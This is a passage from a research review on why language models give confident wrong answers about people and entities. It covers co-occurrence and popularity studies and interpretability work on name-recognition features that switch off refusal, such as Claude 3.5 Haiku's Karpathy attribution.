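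OpenAI has not published the questions, so outside researchers cannot check whether the errors concern the most or least famous people, or how many of the missing facts a model had stored. AA-Omniscience, a newer test, separates knowledge from willingness to guess more directly by measuring how often a model answers anyway when it cannot answer correctly.

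## Films, songs and basketball players: whether fame or association predicts errors

PersonQA's published scores do not show whether errors depend on fame, but researchers have tested this with public questions about films, songs and athletes. Their results seem to conflict, partly because "fame" can mean the popularity of the subject or of the answer, and both differ from how often the subject and answer appear together.

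### Popular subjects and accurate answers

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, asked ten models 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, such as who directed a particular film. They measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. Accuracy rose with popularity, with a correlation of roughly 0.4 for a version of GPT-3 and about 0.1 for the small GPT-Neo 1.3B. Larger models improved mostly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular ones, GPT-3 got 19% right, only slightly more than the much smaller GPT-Neo 20B, which got 16%.

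The pattern was clear for film directors, but accuracy on questions about a subject's country was high at every level of popularity. Mallen and colleagues suggest that models often guess the country from the name, so a right answer does not always mean a model has stored the fact.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its right answer, such as Dante and his birthplace, Florence. For the model BLOOM-176B, accuracy on trivia questions rose from 25% to over 55% as this count rose from 10 to 10,000. Counting only the subject or only the answer also predicted accuracy, but not for questions where the two appeared together in fewer than five documents. This suggests that a subject's fame helps little when the training text rarely links it to the answer.

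The researchers then tested whether these documents cause the higher accuracy. They chose trivia questions, deleted every document that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer (about 30% of the training text), and trained a second model on the rest. This model did much worse than the original on questions that had lost many documents. It also trained for less time, but that probably explains only part of the drop.

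### Wrong answers that often appear with the subject

These two studies predict when a model will be right, but not which wrong answer it will give. *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) examines GPT-J's wrong answers. Kang and Choi could count co-occurrence in the Pile, the text GPT-J was trained on. The numbers below count the documents that mention both the subject and the answer.

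| Question | Right answer | GPT-J's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns Bell Labs? | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |
| Which country produced *La Promesse*? | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |
| Where was Tim Mitchell born? | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Where did Yutaka Abe die? | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |

In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right one did. The share reached 95% for facts whose subject and right answer appeared together least. Part of that increase is to be expected, because almost any wrong answer will appear with the subject more often than a right answer that hardly ever does. A stronger association between the subject and the wrong answer does not explain the remaining 62% of GPT-J's errors overall.

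Co-occurrence can predict an answer without causing it. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, estimated the causal effect for 32 older models, such as BERT, that fill in a blank in a sentence. For each subject, they compared the candidate that most often appears in the same sentence with the runner-up. Apple, for example, shares 269 sentences with the web browser Safari, and Google shares 256. Both counts fall in the range from 100 to 1,000, so the comparison tests whether ranking first gives Apple an extra advantage. The estimated effect is

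Σ P(c) × [P(model gives the candidate | ranks first, c) − P(model gives the candidate | does not rank first, c)]

where c is the range of the count and the sum runs over five ranges. The result was 18.5 percentage points for BERT-base and 19.8 for BERT-large. This was more than the effect of candidates that often appear with the wording of the sentence (12.4 and 9.3 points) or of exact sentences in the training text (3.0 and 4.1 points).

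The answer that ranks first may also be more likely to be correct, so some of the effect could reflect real knowledge. Elazar and colleagues reduced this problem by adding sentences with a changed meaning, such as "Paris is not the capital of", which a model completed with "France". Their estimate still assumes that they measured everything that influences both co-occurrence and the model's answers, which nobody can verify.

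Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, similarly found that models trained further on small amounts of text containing new facts tended to learn which words appear together instead of the facts themselves.

### The questions and measures in "Popular but Wrong"

Ni and colleagues separated the popularity of the subject, the popularity of the answer and the co-occurrence of the two. They also measured how confident models were in their wrong answers. Their questions cover three kinds of subject:

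| Subject | Fact requested | Questions | ChatGPT's accuracy | ChatGPT's average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | Director | 10,964 | 94.2% | 0.986 |
| Song | Performer | 2,157 | 71.9% | 0.947 |
| Basketball player | City of birth | 13,309 | 35.0% | 0.791 |

The six models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the study calls ChatGPT, and five open models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. All are now several generations old. Confidence is the average probability that a model assigns to the tokens of its answer, so a user who sees only the text would not know it.

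Popular films tend to have popular directors and to appear with them in many documents, so a simple correlation could mistake the effect of one measure for the effect of another. Ni and colleagues used partial correlations to reduce this problem. They ranked the questions on each measure, removed the part of each ranking that the other two measures could predict, and correlated the remainder with accuracy or confidence.

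How often a film, song or player appeared together with the right answer was the best predictor of accuracy in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and category. For songs it was the best predictor in all six models, with partial correlations of 0.21 to 0.39. For films the differences were small, and the film's own popularity was a slightly better predictor for ChatGPT (0.094 against 0.083) and Qwen2.5 7B (0.315 against 0.285).

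Ni and colleagues also report that models did better when the requested fact made up a larger part of what is written about a subject, measured as co-occurrence divided by the subject's popularity. At equal co-occurrence, a more popular film has a lower ratio, so models should be less accurate about it, but the partial correlations show higher accuracy for popular films. One possible reason is that the researchers compared questions within ranges of co-occurrence, and the questions with higher ratios in each range may also have had higher co-occurrence counts.

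### Which wrong answers models give, and how confident they are

When ChatGPT was wrong, its answer was more popular than the right one in roughly 40–70% of cases, depending on the kind of subject. A wrong answer picked at random would also be more popular about half the time, so this range alone doesn't show a preference for famous names. The range for the open models was 44–64% on films and songs, which is weak evidence of a preference. The directors ChatGPT wrongly named were usually obscure, with a median of 5 Wikipedia language editions compared with 21 for the right ones.

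Wrong answers also usually had a weaker link to the subject than the right answer did. In the open models, only 5–10% of wrong directors appeared with the film in more documents than the right director did. For four of the five models, the median wrong director shared no Wikipedia document with the film. Errors like GPT-J's answer about Bell Labs do occur, but they are a minority of the wrong answers about films.

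Co-occurrence was much better at predicting which wrong answers ChatGPT would give confidently. These are the partial correlations with its confidence when it was wrong:

| Subject | Co-occurrence of subject and given answer | Popularity of subject | Popularity of given answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 0.499 | 0.060 | −0.112 |
| Song | 0.656 | 0.011 | −0.014 |
| Basketball player | 0.040 | 0.161 | −0.100 |

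For songs, ChatGPT was far more confident in a wrong performer whose name often appears with the song, while the song's popularity made almost no difference. The open models showed the same pattern more weakly, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.46 for co-occurrence. But for films, the popularity of the director the model named predicted confidence better than co-occurrence did in four of the five open models. The figure of 0.656 is therefore the study's clearest case and does not represent its results as a whole.

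Basketball players are an exception. Their names rarely appear with their birthplaces. Even when ChatGPT answered correctly, the median number of documents mentioning both the player and the birthplace was only three. With so few documents to draw on, ChatGPT kept naming the same large cities. Only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct, compared with about 80% for films and songs, and the median wrong city had 186 language editions, against 75 for the right one. This shows a clear preference for popular answers. But because nearly all the cities it named were famous, small differences in their fame were little help in gauging its confidence. The player's own popularity was the best predictor for all three models the researchers could analyze, although the correlations were only about 0.16.

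### A film with a well-known producer

Ni and colleagues give the example of a model that names a film's producer when asked for its director. To illustrate with invented numbers how this could happen, suppose 30 documents mention a film with its director and 90 mention it with its producer. A model that relied only on co-occurrence would name the producer with a probability of 90/120, or 0.75.

A real model also uses the relation in the question. Suppose the words "directed by" double the weight of the person who is known as a director. With D documents for the director and P for the producer, the probability of the wrong answer is

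P / (P + 2D)

| | Film A | Film B | Film C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language editions covering the film | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Documents with the director (D) | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Documents with the producer (P) | 90 | 180 | 30 |
| Probability of naming the producer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

Film B is twice as popular as film A, but the probability of error is the same because the director and the producer each appear with the film twice as often. Film C is as popular as film A, but the error is much less likely because its director appears with it more often. The producer could be equally famous in all three cases. If "directed by" multiplied the director's weight by more than three, the model would name the director even for film A.

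The calculation leaves out the benefit of seeing a fact more often. Film B and its director appear together in twice as many documents, and the results of Kandpal and colleagues suggest that a model would be more likely to learn that fact. A model can therefore make fewer errors about popular subjects on average and still make a confident error about one of them when a wrong name dominates the text about it.

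### Using co-occurrence to detect errors

Right answers usually appear with the subject more often than wrong ones, so co-occurrence can help catch errors. Ni and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate whether an answer was right from the model's confidence and the three measures. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254. The expected calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.356 to 0.050.

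Most of that second improvement came from correcting the models' general overconfidence, not from popularity. A network that received only the model's confidence reduced the calibration error to 0.052, but it distinguished right answers from wrong ones only about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.840 instead of 0.839. Adding co-occurrence raised the AUROC to 0.877. With all three measures, the share of answers that the researchers could correctly label as right or wrong rose from 77.1% to 83.7%.

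On films and songs, co-occurrence alone labeled about 87% of answers correctly, compared with 81–82% for the model's own confidence. A program could therefore catch many wrong directors by checking how many Wikipedia documents mention both the film and the named director. This method would help little with basketball players, where co-occurrence labeled 62% of answers correctly, and it would miss the producer of film A. When the models estimated popularity and co-occurrence themselves, the overall share of answers labeled correctly rose only to 79.0%.

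### When the wrong candidate is more famous

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that models make fewer mistakes when the wrong option is the more famous one, the opposite of what would happen if they simply preferred famous names. They paired scientists with similar careers and wrote 2,925 descriptions that fit both members of a pair except for one detail. One question asks the model to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a foreign member of the Royal Society but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The answer is Witten, because Einstein won the prize.

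Hu and colleagues scored fame by averaging the length, page views and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page, after putting the three on a common scale. Error rates were lower in all eight model settings when the wrong candidate was more famous. Four of them are shown here:

| Model | Errors when the wrong candidate is more famous | Errors otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 8.2% | 13.5% |
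| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 17.4% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 34.7% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 1.8% | 3.5% |

A likely explanation is that the model more often knows the detail that rules out a wrong candidate when that candidate is more famous. To reject Einstein, for example, it has to recall that he won the Nobel Prize, which a great deal of text mentions. The researchers also asked about the decisive detail separately for each scientist. When GPT-5.2 at high thinking got exactly one of these two questions right, it chose the wrong scientist 46% of the time if it had missed the fact that ruled that scientist out, and 32% of the time if it had missed the fact about the correct scientist.

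Missing knowledge explains only some of these errors. In 61% of the cases where Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low thinking chose the wrong scientist, it had already answered both separate questions correctly. Including both scientists' profiles in the prompt reduced its error rate from 23.9% to 0.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a strong association between a scientist and a prize, institution or field can override the decisive detail. They did not measure such associations in training text, so this is an interpretation.

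### Multiple-choice questions with famous wrong options

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They had GPT-4o suggest wrong answers to 12,210 questions, then built several versions of each question in which the popularity of the wrong options varied. They tested 22 open models on all versions. In one version, the right choice was "none of the above", and the other options were one very popular name and two little-known ones. Models chose "none of the above" 11% of the time and the popular name 34% of the time.

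The remaining 55% went to the two little-known names, or about 27.5% each. Among answers that gave a name, the popular option received 34 of 89, or 38%, compared with 33% under an even split. The models' main failure was choosing a name at all, and fame had a smaller influence on which one they chose.

In another version, every wrong option was more popular than the right one. Abdallah and colleagues report a correlation as strong as −0.89 between the popularity of a model's choice and its being right. That is largely built into the design, because any mistake meant choosing a more popular option. Accuracy is a better test. These results are for the questions from one of the four source datasets, with Llama and Qwen as examples of the open models:

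| Model | Random wrong options | All wrong options more popular | All wrong options less popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

Popular wrong options made almost no difference to the two small models' scores but lowered the two commercial models' scores by 6 to 7 percentage points. The small models' scores did fall by about 5 or 6 points when the wrong options were one very popular name and two moderately popular ones. So the popularity of a wrong option can cause errors, but the effect is modest and may be hard to isolate, because replacing an option changes both how famous it is and how well it suits the question. Abdallah and colleagues note that a famous but irrelevant name can be easier to reject than an obscure but plausible one.

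It is unclear whether more capable models are less prone to such errors. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) tested whether models could match concepts to their identification codes. When weaker models such as Pythia-12B were wrong, they tended to give answers that are common on the web, but GPT-4 did not. But Ni and colleagues found that confidence in wrong answers depended on co-occurrence about as much in larger Qwen2.5 models as in smaller ones.

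### Three variables behind one claim

The studies ask models to do different things and vary the popularity of different names:

| Study | The model's task | Whose popularity varies |
|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | Write an answer about a named subject | The subject and whatever answer the model gives |
| Hu and colleagues | Choose which of two scientists fits a description | The two candidates |
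| Abdallah and colleagues | Choose one of four options | The wrong options, with the question unchanged |

The claim that fame causes confident error therefore combines at least three claims. The first is that models are more confident in errors about famous subjects. This has little support on films and songs and weak support on basketball players, and models are also more often right about famous subjects. The second is that models favor famous answers. This holds for birthplaces and some multiple-choice questions, but a famous wrong answer can also be easier to rule out. The third is that a close association between subject and answer makes models more confident in a wrong answer. This has the strongest support, especially for songs.

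The risk of error on a question about a celebrity should therefore depend less on the person's fame than on whether text about them contains a prominent wrong answer of the type the question asks for, such as a city where a politician lived for years but was not born. Without such an alternative, a model may give a wrong answer with low confidence or guess something generally common, as ChatGPT did with large cities.

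These experiments provide much less evidence about declining to answer. Hu and colleagues required a choice between two names, and Ni and colleagues excluded questions that a model did not answer when they tested their error detector. Only the "none of the above" questions offered anything like a way to decline, and choosing that option asserts that every name is wrong, which is different from answering "I don't know."

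### How well Wikipedia stands in for training text

There is some evidence that co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia are a good substitute for those from training text. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of documents that mention both subject and answer, and compared the ranking from Wikipedia with those from four large collections of training text. The correlations were between 0.87 and 0.91. But trivia questions tend to be about well-documented facts, and the researchers dropped questions for which they found no documents.

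Measures of popularity are less reliable. Abdallah and colleagues compared page views with the probability each model gives a name when no question is asked, a rough measure of the model's familiarity with the name. The correlation averaged 0.70 but ranged from 0.51 to 0.85 across the 22 models, so page views can be a good substitute for familiarity in some models but a mediocre one in others. Ni and colleagues counted language editions, which are also hard to compare between kinds of answer. ChatGPT's median correct answer had 28 editions for directors and 132 for cities, but the cities do not necessarily appear almost five times as often in its training text.

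Many shared documents do not state the fact. Kandpal and colleagues read one for each of 300 trivia questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and 40% were no help. Wikipedia counts can also be small. For the songs that ChatGPT got wrong, the median was 7 documents for the right performer and 4.5 for the wrong one, so a few passing mentions could change which performer had more.

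Errors in these measures can also distort a comparison between them. If language editions capture a song's popularity poorly, a partial correlation cannot fully remove the effect of popularity, and some of that effect will be attributed to co-occurrence. This could exaggerate the gap between 0.656 and 0.011, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Researchers could check by repeating the test on OLMo with counts from its own training text. To establish a cause, they would also have to train copies of a model on texts that differ in how often a song appears with the wrong performer, while keeping the popularity of both the same.

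## The paper Andrej Karpathy did not write: how recognizing a name switches off refusal

The experiments on films, songs and scientists gave models little or no chance to decline, so they cannot explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson but credited Andrej Karpathy with one he did not write. Two studies looked for the cause inside the models. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found features in Google's Gemma 2 models that respond differently to known and unknown names. Altering these features changed the models' answers. Lindsey and colleagues then traced a similar mechanism in Haiku and applied it to the Karpathy question.

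### Finding features for known and unknown names

Gemma 2 2B represents each token as a list of 2,304 numbers, which are hard to interpret one by one. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here x is the original list and b is a constant. Each d is a direction, a fixed pattern of 2,304 numbers, and each a is the strength of that direction for the current token. Training penalizes the difference between x and the sum, as well as every nonzero a, so the network learns to describe a token with only a few directions. Researchers call a direction and its strength a feature, and they can often tell what a feature responds to by reading the text that activates it.

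Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata and asked Gemma for several facts about each. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the rest. They then gave every feature a score:

score = share of known subjects that activate it − share of unknown subjects that activate it

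A feature that was active for 80% of known players and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75 (0.80 minus 0.05). To find features for unknown subjects, the researchers reversed the subtraction. They wanted features that work for all kinds of subject, so they ranked each feature by its lowest score across players, films, cities and songs.

The best features were in the middle layers. The known-subject feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-subject feature was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent "20 Angry Men". The researchers also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-subject feature was active for 53% of the songs and the known-subject feature for 6%.

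On ordinary web pages, Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between the features' activity and how predictable a token was, which suggests that the features don't simply register the unlikely token sequences in unfamiliar names. Gemma had answered at least two questions correctly about every known subject, so the known-subject feature could be responding either to a familiar name or to the presence of stored facts. The two usually occur together, but in the Karpathy error the name may have been familiar while the relevant facts were missing.

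### Making Gemma decline or invent

To test whether the features influence the model's behavior, the researchers added a multiple of a feature's direction to the representation while the model was reading a question:

x_new = x + αd

This technique is called steering, and α sets its strength. They applied it to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained to decline some questions, and asked the model 100 questions about unknown subjects.

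Strengthening the unknown-subject feature made the model decline nearly all of them, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. When the researchers altered the model's parameters so that no component could write in that feature's direction, the model refused much less often.

Strengthening the known-subject feature had a weaker effect. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, but invented an answer when the feature was strengthened. But across all the questions, refusals fell only slightly, and in Llama 3.1 8B they did not fall at all. The Karpathy error would require a signal of familiarity to make a model invent facts. The study supports this less strongly than it supports the claim that a signal of unfamiliarity makes a model decline.

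Gemma's answers also depend on the strength of the steering. Without steering, Gemma gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, an American basketball player it lacked information about. With α at 200, it responded that it had no access to such information, and at 400 that it could find nothing about him. At 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 1,200 it produced a stray word fragment before declining. In their main tests, Ferrando and colleagues set α between 400 and 550, which made the added pattern about twice as large as the representation.

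The sparse autoencoders were trained on the pretrained version of Gemma. Their directions also influence refusals in the chat version, so Ferrando and colleagues suggest that post-training reuses a distinction between known and unknown names that the model had already learned.

### The effect on attention

These features also affect the last step of recall, in which attention retrieves an attribute from the subject's name. Attention consists of units called heads, and Ferrando and colleagues identified some that carry attributes. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one head in layer 18 promotes words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. Such heads attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones.

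Strengthening the unknown-subject feature reduced this attention, even for known names, and strengthening the known-subject feature increased it. Adding any large pattern might disturb attention, so the researchers compared each feature with ten random ones. The known-subject feature raised attention significantly more than all ten random ones did in both Gemma models, and significantly more than seven of them did in Llama. The unknown-subject feature lowered attention significantly more than nine of the random ones did in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but it outdid only one of them in the larger Gemma 2 9B.

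Recognition may therefore influence what a model retrieves as well as whether it answers. Stronger attention to a name like Karpathy's could help the model retrieve general associations such as deep learning, even if it retrieves no paper. Nobody has tested this in Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues took the model's attention patterns as given, so their method could not detect such an effect.

### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

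Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool, which replaces a model's MLPs with 30 million features. For a single prompt, they graphed which features raised or lowered the activity of others. The graph describes the replacement model, not Haiku itself, so they tested its predictions by strengthening or suppressing the same features in Haiku.

The researchers first examined the question of which sport Michael Batkin plays, which Haiku had declined to answer. Features related to sports promoted the name of a sport, while competing features they labeled "can't answer" promoted an apology. The "can't answer" features are active when the assistant corrects a user or lacks the information to reply.

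Two sets of features helped activate the "can't answer" features. One set responds to the chat format itself, whatever the user asks, so Haiku starts every conversation with some tendency to decline. The other set responds to unknown names, and the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names had activated it. Haiku apparently treats a name as unknown by default.

Features specific to Michael Jordan activated others that the researchers labeled "known entity" and "known answer". These inhibited the "can't answer" features, so Haiku answered "Basketball" instead of declining. Features for Jordan also promoted basketball in particular, while the word "sport" in the question promoted sports in general.

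The prompt about Batkin still pushes Haiku toward naming some sport. When the researchers strengthened the known-entity and known-answer features in that prompt, Haiku stopped declining and named an apparently random sport, in one case chess.

### Josh Batson and Andrej Karpathy

Lindsey and colleagues found the same groups of features when they asked Haiku to name a paper by Batson and one by Karpathy. Batson's name activated two unknown-name features and none of the known-answer features found with Jordan, and Haiku declined. Karpathy's name activated several of the known-entity and known-answer features, though only weakly compared with Jordan's name. These features inhibited the ones that promote declining, and Haiku gave an answer.

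| Question about | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Strengthen known-entity and known-answer | Names a seemingly random sport |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress known-answer | Sometimes replies with words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate unknown-name | Does not decline |
| Batson's paper | Activate known-answer | Invents an answer |
| Karpathy's paper | Suppress known-entity and known-answer | Eventually declines |

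The last result is the most direct evidence about the Karpathy error. Suppressing the features that mark his name as known led Haiku to decline the same question.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how weak recognition could be enough. Let D be the default tendency to decline, U the support from unknown-name features, K the inhibition from known-entity and known-answer features, and A the push toward answering. The model declines if

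D + U − K > A

Suppose D is 6 and A is 4 for every question.

| Name | U | K | D + U − K | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batson | 2 | 0 | 8 | Declines |
| Karpathy | 0 | 3 | 3 | Answers |
| Jordan | 0 | 6 | 0 | Answers |

Karpathy's name produces half as much inhibition as Jordan's, but that is enough to prevent a refusal. The model would decline only if 6 − K were greater than 4, so K would have to fall below 2, and a slight reduction would not be enough. This fits the finding that the researchers had to suppress the features substantially. In Haiku, the features also affect one another, so real strengths would not add up this neatly.

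### Choosing a plausible paper

Once its tendency to decline is suppressed, Haiku still has to produce the most likely continuation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it draws on what it has learned about Karpathy. It associates him with deep learning, and "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" is among the best-known papers in that field. The paper is real, but its attribution to Karpathy is a profile-consistent invention. Haiku had no profile of Batkin to draw on, which would explain why its forced answers about him looked random.

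The study explains why Haiku didn't decline to answer better than it explains why Haiku failed to give a correct title. Karpathy's papers are public, and Haiku may well have stored some of their titles. His 2014 paper "Large-scale Video Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks" has a title only a few words different from the false answer. The ImageNet paper, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, is far more famous, so its title may have overridden Karpathy's.

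To help settle this, someone could ask Haiku who wrote the video paper, or give it the opening of its abstract and ask for the authors. Right answers would suggest that Haiku had stored the link between Karpathy and the paper but failed to retrieve it. In that case, a stronger tendency to decline would have prevented the false answer but also hidden a fact that a better question could bring out.

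Besides recognizing a name or not, a model may also have some indication that a particular answer is wrong. In Gemma 2B, an older chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, the feature responds to undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The researchers had excluded every question the model declined, so they found this feature in cases where the model answered anyway.

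### Do models rely on these features?

The Karpathy example is a single naturally occurring error in a model from October 2024. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published the successes. They also had to change features by large amounts relative to the features' activity in the original prompts. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

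The unknown-name features did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question, but the explanation can accommodate this. In the calculation above, U would have to exceed 4, more than twice its value for Batson, to outweigh the inhibition from Jordan's name. But the explanation could also have accommodated a refusal, so it is weak unless someone measures the actual strengths.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, made such measurements for the two main features that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma 2 2B. They reproduced the steering result, raising refusals on questions about unknown subjects from 33% to 79%. They then set the unknown-subject feature, only at the last token of the name, to a high value that it reaches without steering. Refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting the feature at the same token to the far higher value that steering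 produces raised refusals by 12 points.

In a second test, Che and Li paired questions about known and unknown subjects and swapped the features' natural values. For the first direction of the swap, they calculated

share transferred = (R′ − R_known) / (R_unknown − R_known)

where R_known and R_unknown are the refusal rates for the two groups, and R′ is the rate for known subjects after they receive the values from unknown ones. A share of 1 would mean that the feature accounts for the whole difference. They also did the reverse, giving unknown subjects the values from known ones, and measured how much of the difference disappeared.

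| What they swapped | Share transferred to known subjects | Share removed from unknown subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Known-subject feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Unknown-subject feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Average difference, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Average difference, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

Gemma's refusal rates differed by 27.7 points between the two groups, so a share of 0.12 is only about 3.4 points. None of the four single-feature results was statistically distinguishable from zero, but with 148 pairs the test could have missed a small effect.

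For the last two rows, Che and Li instead used the average difference between a model's representations of known and unknown names, which captures more than any single feature can. In Llama, transferring this difference reproduced most of the gap in refusals, while removing it had little effect, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, removing it had the larger effect. A familiarity signal can therefore influence refusals at natural strengths, but the two published features seem to capture only a small part of it.

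The known-subject feature also seems to contribute little to recall. Che and Li asked the same questions using a common and a rare name for each subject, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole representation of the common name into the question with the rare name recovered nearly all of that gain, but copying only the known-subject feature recovered none.

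Other attempts at steering have had mixed results. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues found that a probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B could perfectly separate real subjects from invented ones, such as the country "Norlandia". They then amplified a feature that was active for 88% of the invented subjects and none of the real ones, but even amplifying it to 50 times its strength didn't make the model decline more often. The feature may come too late to affect much, since it is in layer 22 of 26, whereas the one from Ferrando and colleagues is in layer 15. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering the newer Gemma 4 12B along a direction for familiarity raised refusals to 100% for well-known names and reduced them to zero for unknown ones.

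The case for the Haiku circuit would be much stronger if Anthropic repeated Che and Li's swap with Batson and Karpathy, giving each prompt the feature values that occur naturally in the other. If Haiku then named a paper for Batson and declined to name one for Karpathy, recognition at ordinary strength would be enough to explain the error.

### Models that answer by default

Not every model declines by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. It answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. All the refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. It attempted all 296 questions about earlier facts, including who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer is Rod Steiger,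 but Qwen confidently named someone else.

Kazei found a feature that was active in all of Qwen's refusals and made their usual opening, "As of my knowledge cutoff", more likely. Kazei found no comparable feature for the wrong answers, and concludes that Qwen answers by default and declines only when something triggers it, the reverse of the pattern in Haiku. If so, there was no default refusal for recognition of the Academy Awards to switch off. However, the sparse autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the model's activity, so it could have missed a feature for wrong answers.

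Another model in the study, Llama 3.2 3B, declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it did not answer correctly. Kazei considers this closer to Haiku's pattern and suspects that post-training determines which behavior is the default.

Kazei's steering experiments also suggest that a model's first word does not fully determine whether it answers or declines. When Kazei steered Qwen toward refusing on 30 questions it had answered wrongly, 97% of the new replies began like refusals, but only 30% ended as refusals, and the rest gave an answer. Steering Qwen toward answering on 30 questions it had refused turned up to 77% of the refusals into wrong answers, so it apparently could have answered few of those questions correctly.

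Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, describe a third pattern, in which a tendency to decline exists but acts too late. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable questions and on unanswerable ones, which have no definite answer or lack the necessary information. Before a model writes anything, it gives every possible first token a score. The researchers compared two of these scores:

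Δ = z_answer − z_decline

where z_answer is the highest score for a token that begins an answer and z_decline is the highest for one that begins a refusal. If Δ is positive, the model favors answering. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of 3.25, which made the best answering token e^3.25, or about 26, times as likely as the best declining one.

Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, but on average it was still zero or higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced Δ to a small set of attention heads and MLPs. Those that favor answering tend to be in earlier layers. Even when a model ended up declining, the balance moved toward an answer through the first 80% of its layers and reversed only after that. Strengthening the components that favor declining reduced false answers but did not eliminate them, even at 1,000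 times their normal output.

This account is partly compatible with the one for Haiku, since a component that suppresses a tendency to decline could also look, in this kind of analysis, like one that favors answering. But Nguyen and colleagues study only why models answer unanswerable questions, and explicitly exclude wrong answers to answerable ones. The question about Karpathy has several right answers, so their results do not show whether the same late correction occurs when a model recognizes a name but cannot produce the fact.

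## Polish athletes: recognizing a name without knowing the facts

A model can distinguish famous names from unfamiliar ones almost perfectly and still get the facts about famous people wrong. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured recognition and accuracy on the same athletes in four Bielik models, which were built for Polish and have 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters.

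### Famous, obscure and invented athletes

Brzezinka chose 42 famous Polish athletes, such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski and the ski jumper Adam Małysz, and 42 real but obscure ones, such as players in lower leagues. A third group consisted of 42 invented names in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz". Brzezinka asked in Polish who each person was and requested a one-sentence answer, changing only the name each time.

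The measurements come from the last token of the question, before the model has produced any of its answer. One method was a probe trained to separate famous names from invented ones. The other, activation spread, measures whether activity in an MLP is concentrated in a few neurons or spread over many. It turns the activity a of each neuron into a share p:

pᵢ = aᵢ² / (a₁² + a₂² + …)

concentration = p₁² + p₂² + …

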